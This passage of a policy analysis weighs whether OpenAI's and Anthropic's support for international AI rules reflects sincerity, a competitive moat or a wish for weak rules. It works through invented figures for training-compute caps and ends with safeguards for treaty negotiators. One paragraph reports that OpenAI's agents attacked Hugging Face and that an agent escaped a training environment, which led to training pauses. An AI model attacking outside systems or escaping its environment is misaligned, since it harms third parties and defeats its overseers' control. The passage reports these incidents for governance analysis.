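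None of this restricts the training or release of a commercial model. The companies had no binding text to support or oppose, so the predictions in the last row of the table remain untested.

Amodei's support for denying chips to Chinese developers is consistent with both readings. It raises the costs of Anthropic's rivals, but someone who sincerely held his stated fear that an authoritarian government could use AI for conquest or repression would ask for the same controls. Access to chips is also one of the more valuable things the United States could offer China in return for limits on training. If that trade were proposed, negotiators should expect Anthropic to argue against it, whichever reading is right.

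Both companies' steps on inspection go beyond paperwork. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Apollo Research (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, has announced a pilot "towards embedded evaluations" with OpenAI. This is modest evidence against the weak-rules reading. However, the arrangements are voluntary, and admitting a friendly research group doesn't show that a company would admit inspectors from an international agency.

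OpenAI has also paused its own work. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. In September, OpenAI paused again after an agent escaped from a training environment, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". Any company might stop after losing control of its agents, if only to avoid lawsuits, so the pauses are weak evidence about motive. But they show that a frontier company can pause some of its training for weeks and survive, and a negotiator could cite them to anyone who calls a coordinated pause impractical.

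OpenAI's Pachocki wants mandatory safety bars, but the company has also pledged to build a voluntary, industry-led standards effort "with or without government support", and to seek compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop. In July Lehane presented the state laws and the coming federal standard as groundwork for a US-led global framework. Nobody can block a release under those state laws, so a treaty that only extended them to other countries would be weak too.

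Kanchwala reports in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* that Altman has supported independent auditors and shared standards while warning against concentrating AI in a few hands. This doesn't resolve the inconsistency, because the dispute is over what the auditors could do. Nathan Calvin of Encode raised the same difficulty in April, when he called an OpenAI policy paper a real improvement but pointed to the lobbying that OpenAI's leaders support through Leading the Future (Fortune, 2026). On international rules, as on domestic ones, OpenAI's record fits the weak-rules reading better than the other two, with Pachocki's essay as the main exception.

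Anthropic's record abroad is harder to interpret. It called the Paris AI summit of February 2025 a missed opportunity when many governments had lost interest in AI safety. It has since asked for legal limits on its own models at home. Internationally, it has proposed coordination among sovereign countries but has not suggested a number for a limit. The coalition it proposes would suit a company that wanted protection from Chinese competitors as well as one that feared authoritarian power, and Anthropic has not yet had to choose between those aims in the talks.

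The choice of forum also affects who gets heard. Brookings (2026) contrasts the G7 summit, where AI executives sat with the leaders, with the United Nations dialogue in Geneva, to which all 193 member states were invited. The G7 lunch included more than the leading American companies. AI Brief's *Macron and Altman call for G7 AI cooperation* (2026), summarising an Associated Press report, lists Meta and two smaller developers, Mistral and Cohere, among those present. A company that wanted protection from competitors might have preferred them to stay away, but governments invited them, so their attendance is not evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic wanted.

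### Example: a cap on training computation

Suppose governments consider a cap on how much computation anyone may use to train a model. The leading company's largest run so far took 100 units, the runner-up's took 60 and a follower's took 20. (All the figures are invented.) Without a rule, each company would double its largest run every six months. A company whose largest run is *s* would then reach a cap of *K* after this many months:

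6 × log₂(K ÷ s)

A cap of 110 units, just above the leader's largest run, would not restrict any company on the day governments signed. But the leader could make its largest run only 10 per cent bigger, whereas without the cap it would reach 200 units in six months. The runner-up would reach the cap in about five months and the follower in about fifteen. After that, no company would have an advantage in training computation.

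| Rule | Leader (100) | Runner-up (60) | Follower (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 110 | Grows 10%, then stops | Reaches 110 in about 5 months | Reaches 110 in about 15 months |
| Cap of 50, existing models exempt | Keeps its 100-unit model | Keeps its 60-unit model | Stops at 50 after about 8 months |
| Cap of 50, no exemption | Withdraws its 100-unit model | Withdraws its 60-unit model | Reaches 50 in about 8 months |
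| Each company may double its run once a year | 200 after a year | 120 after a year | 40 after a year |

The leader's support for the cap of 110 would be ambiguous. A sincere company would like the cap because it stops the next jump in scale. A company seeking a moat might also accept it, since no rival could overtake the leader by spending more, although followers could catch up. Even a company that wanted weak rules could sign if a committee could raise the cap before the company reached it. That company would prefer a cap of 1,000, which the leader wouldn't reach for about 20 months.

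Whether a cap of 50 is a much bigger sacrifice for the leader depends on what happens to existing models. If the treaty exempts them, the leader keeps a model twice as large as anything a newcomer may legally train. This gives the leader a nearly perfect moat, which it could present to the public as an act of restraint. Without the exemption, the leader has to withdraw its best model and return to the level that the follower will reach in eight months. The moat and weak-rules readings both predict that a leader would oppose a cap without the exemption, so its support would be strong evidence of sincerity.

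Opposition would be much weaker evidence of insincerity. Pachocki argues, for example, that the world needs powerful, aligned models to defend itself against dangerous ones, and someone who believes this could sincerely refuse to withdraw a model already in use. A follower's support for the strict cap would also mean little, because the cap would remove its competitors' advantage and require it to give up nothing for eight months. Negotiators therefore need to know whether a company is ahead or behind before they interpret its vote.

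Of the rules without an exemption, the limit on annual growth would best suit a leader that wanted a moat. After a year, the leader's training run would still be five times the size of the follower's. A sincere company might also support the limit, because it would slow growth. A negotiator could tell the two kinds of company apart by offering a fixed cap that slowed the leader by the same amount.

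All of these rules would weaken as training became more efficient. If developers learned to get the same capability from half the computation, a cap of 110 units would permit models as capable as 220-unit models are today. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar point in arguing for measuring perplexity rather than computation alone. The cap would also have to count reinforcement learning, or companies would move their computation there, as Kaplan expects under a limit on pretraining loss.

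### Safeguards for negotiators

Governments can arrange the talks so that Altman's and Amodei's real motives matter less, since they can't postpone a treaty until they have settled what those motives are.

Negotiators could publish every text that a company gives them, with its name and the date. Outsiders could then compare the requests, including those that failed, with the final treaty and see whether a company had asked for something different in private. The leak of Anthropic's draft bill showed how useful this would be. But companies would give less candid advice, and publishing some proposals would reveal details that could help an attacker. An official outside the negotiating team could remove those details and record the reason, though this would take time and sometimes conceal too much.

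Independent technical staff would help under every reading. They could catch a standard that only one company can meet, or a test so narrow that every model passes. They would also help a sincere company whose preferred rule was mistaken. But they would need salaries that compete with the industry's, enough computing power to run their own tests, and access to unreleased models. Many suitable people have worked for a frontier company or hope to. Strict cooling-off periods would reduce that conflict of interest but would also exclude some of the people who know most.

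Open-weight developers should have seats when negotiators discuss duties that affect published weights. They would notice at once if a clause required them to recall copies they no longer control. They also have money at stake, and could use their seats to argue for an exemption that leaves a dangerous model available to anyone. Since the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, seating them would also give Chinese industry a voice in addition to its government's. A right to comment on drafts, without a veto, would keep most of the benefit, though it would still lengthen the talks.

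The treaty body, not the companies, should choose the inspectors. Governments could try this before they sign anything, with trial visits like those the chemical industry arranged, and find out which companies cooperate. Every additional person with access raises the risk of theft or espionage, and the American government may be more reluctant than the companies to let foreign inspectors in. Keeping model weights on the company's computers during tests would lower the risk, but inspectors would then have to trust equipment the company controls.

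Finally, negotiators could ask each company for written answers to the questions that distinguish the readings: what numerical limit it would accept, whether its existing models would be exempt, and which small developers should be left out. A company could answer strategically, and it might later have good reasons to change its mind. But asking takes almost no effort, and a company that had called for international limits would find it awkward to refuse to name one.
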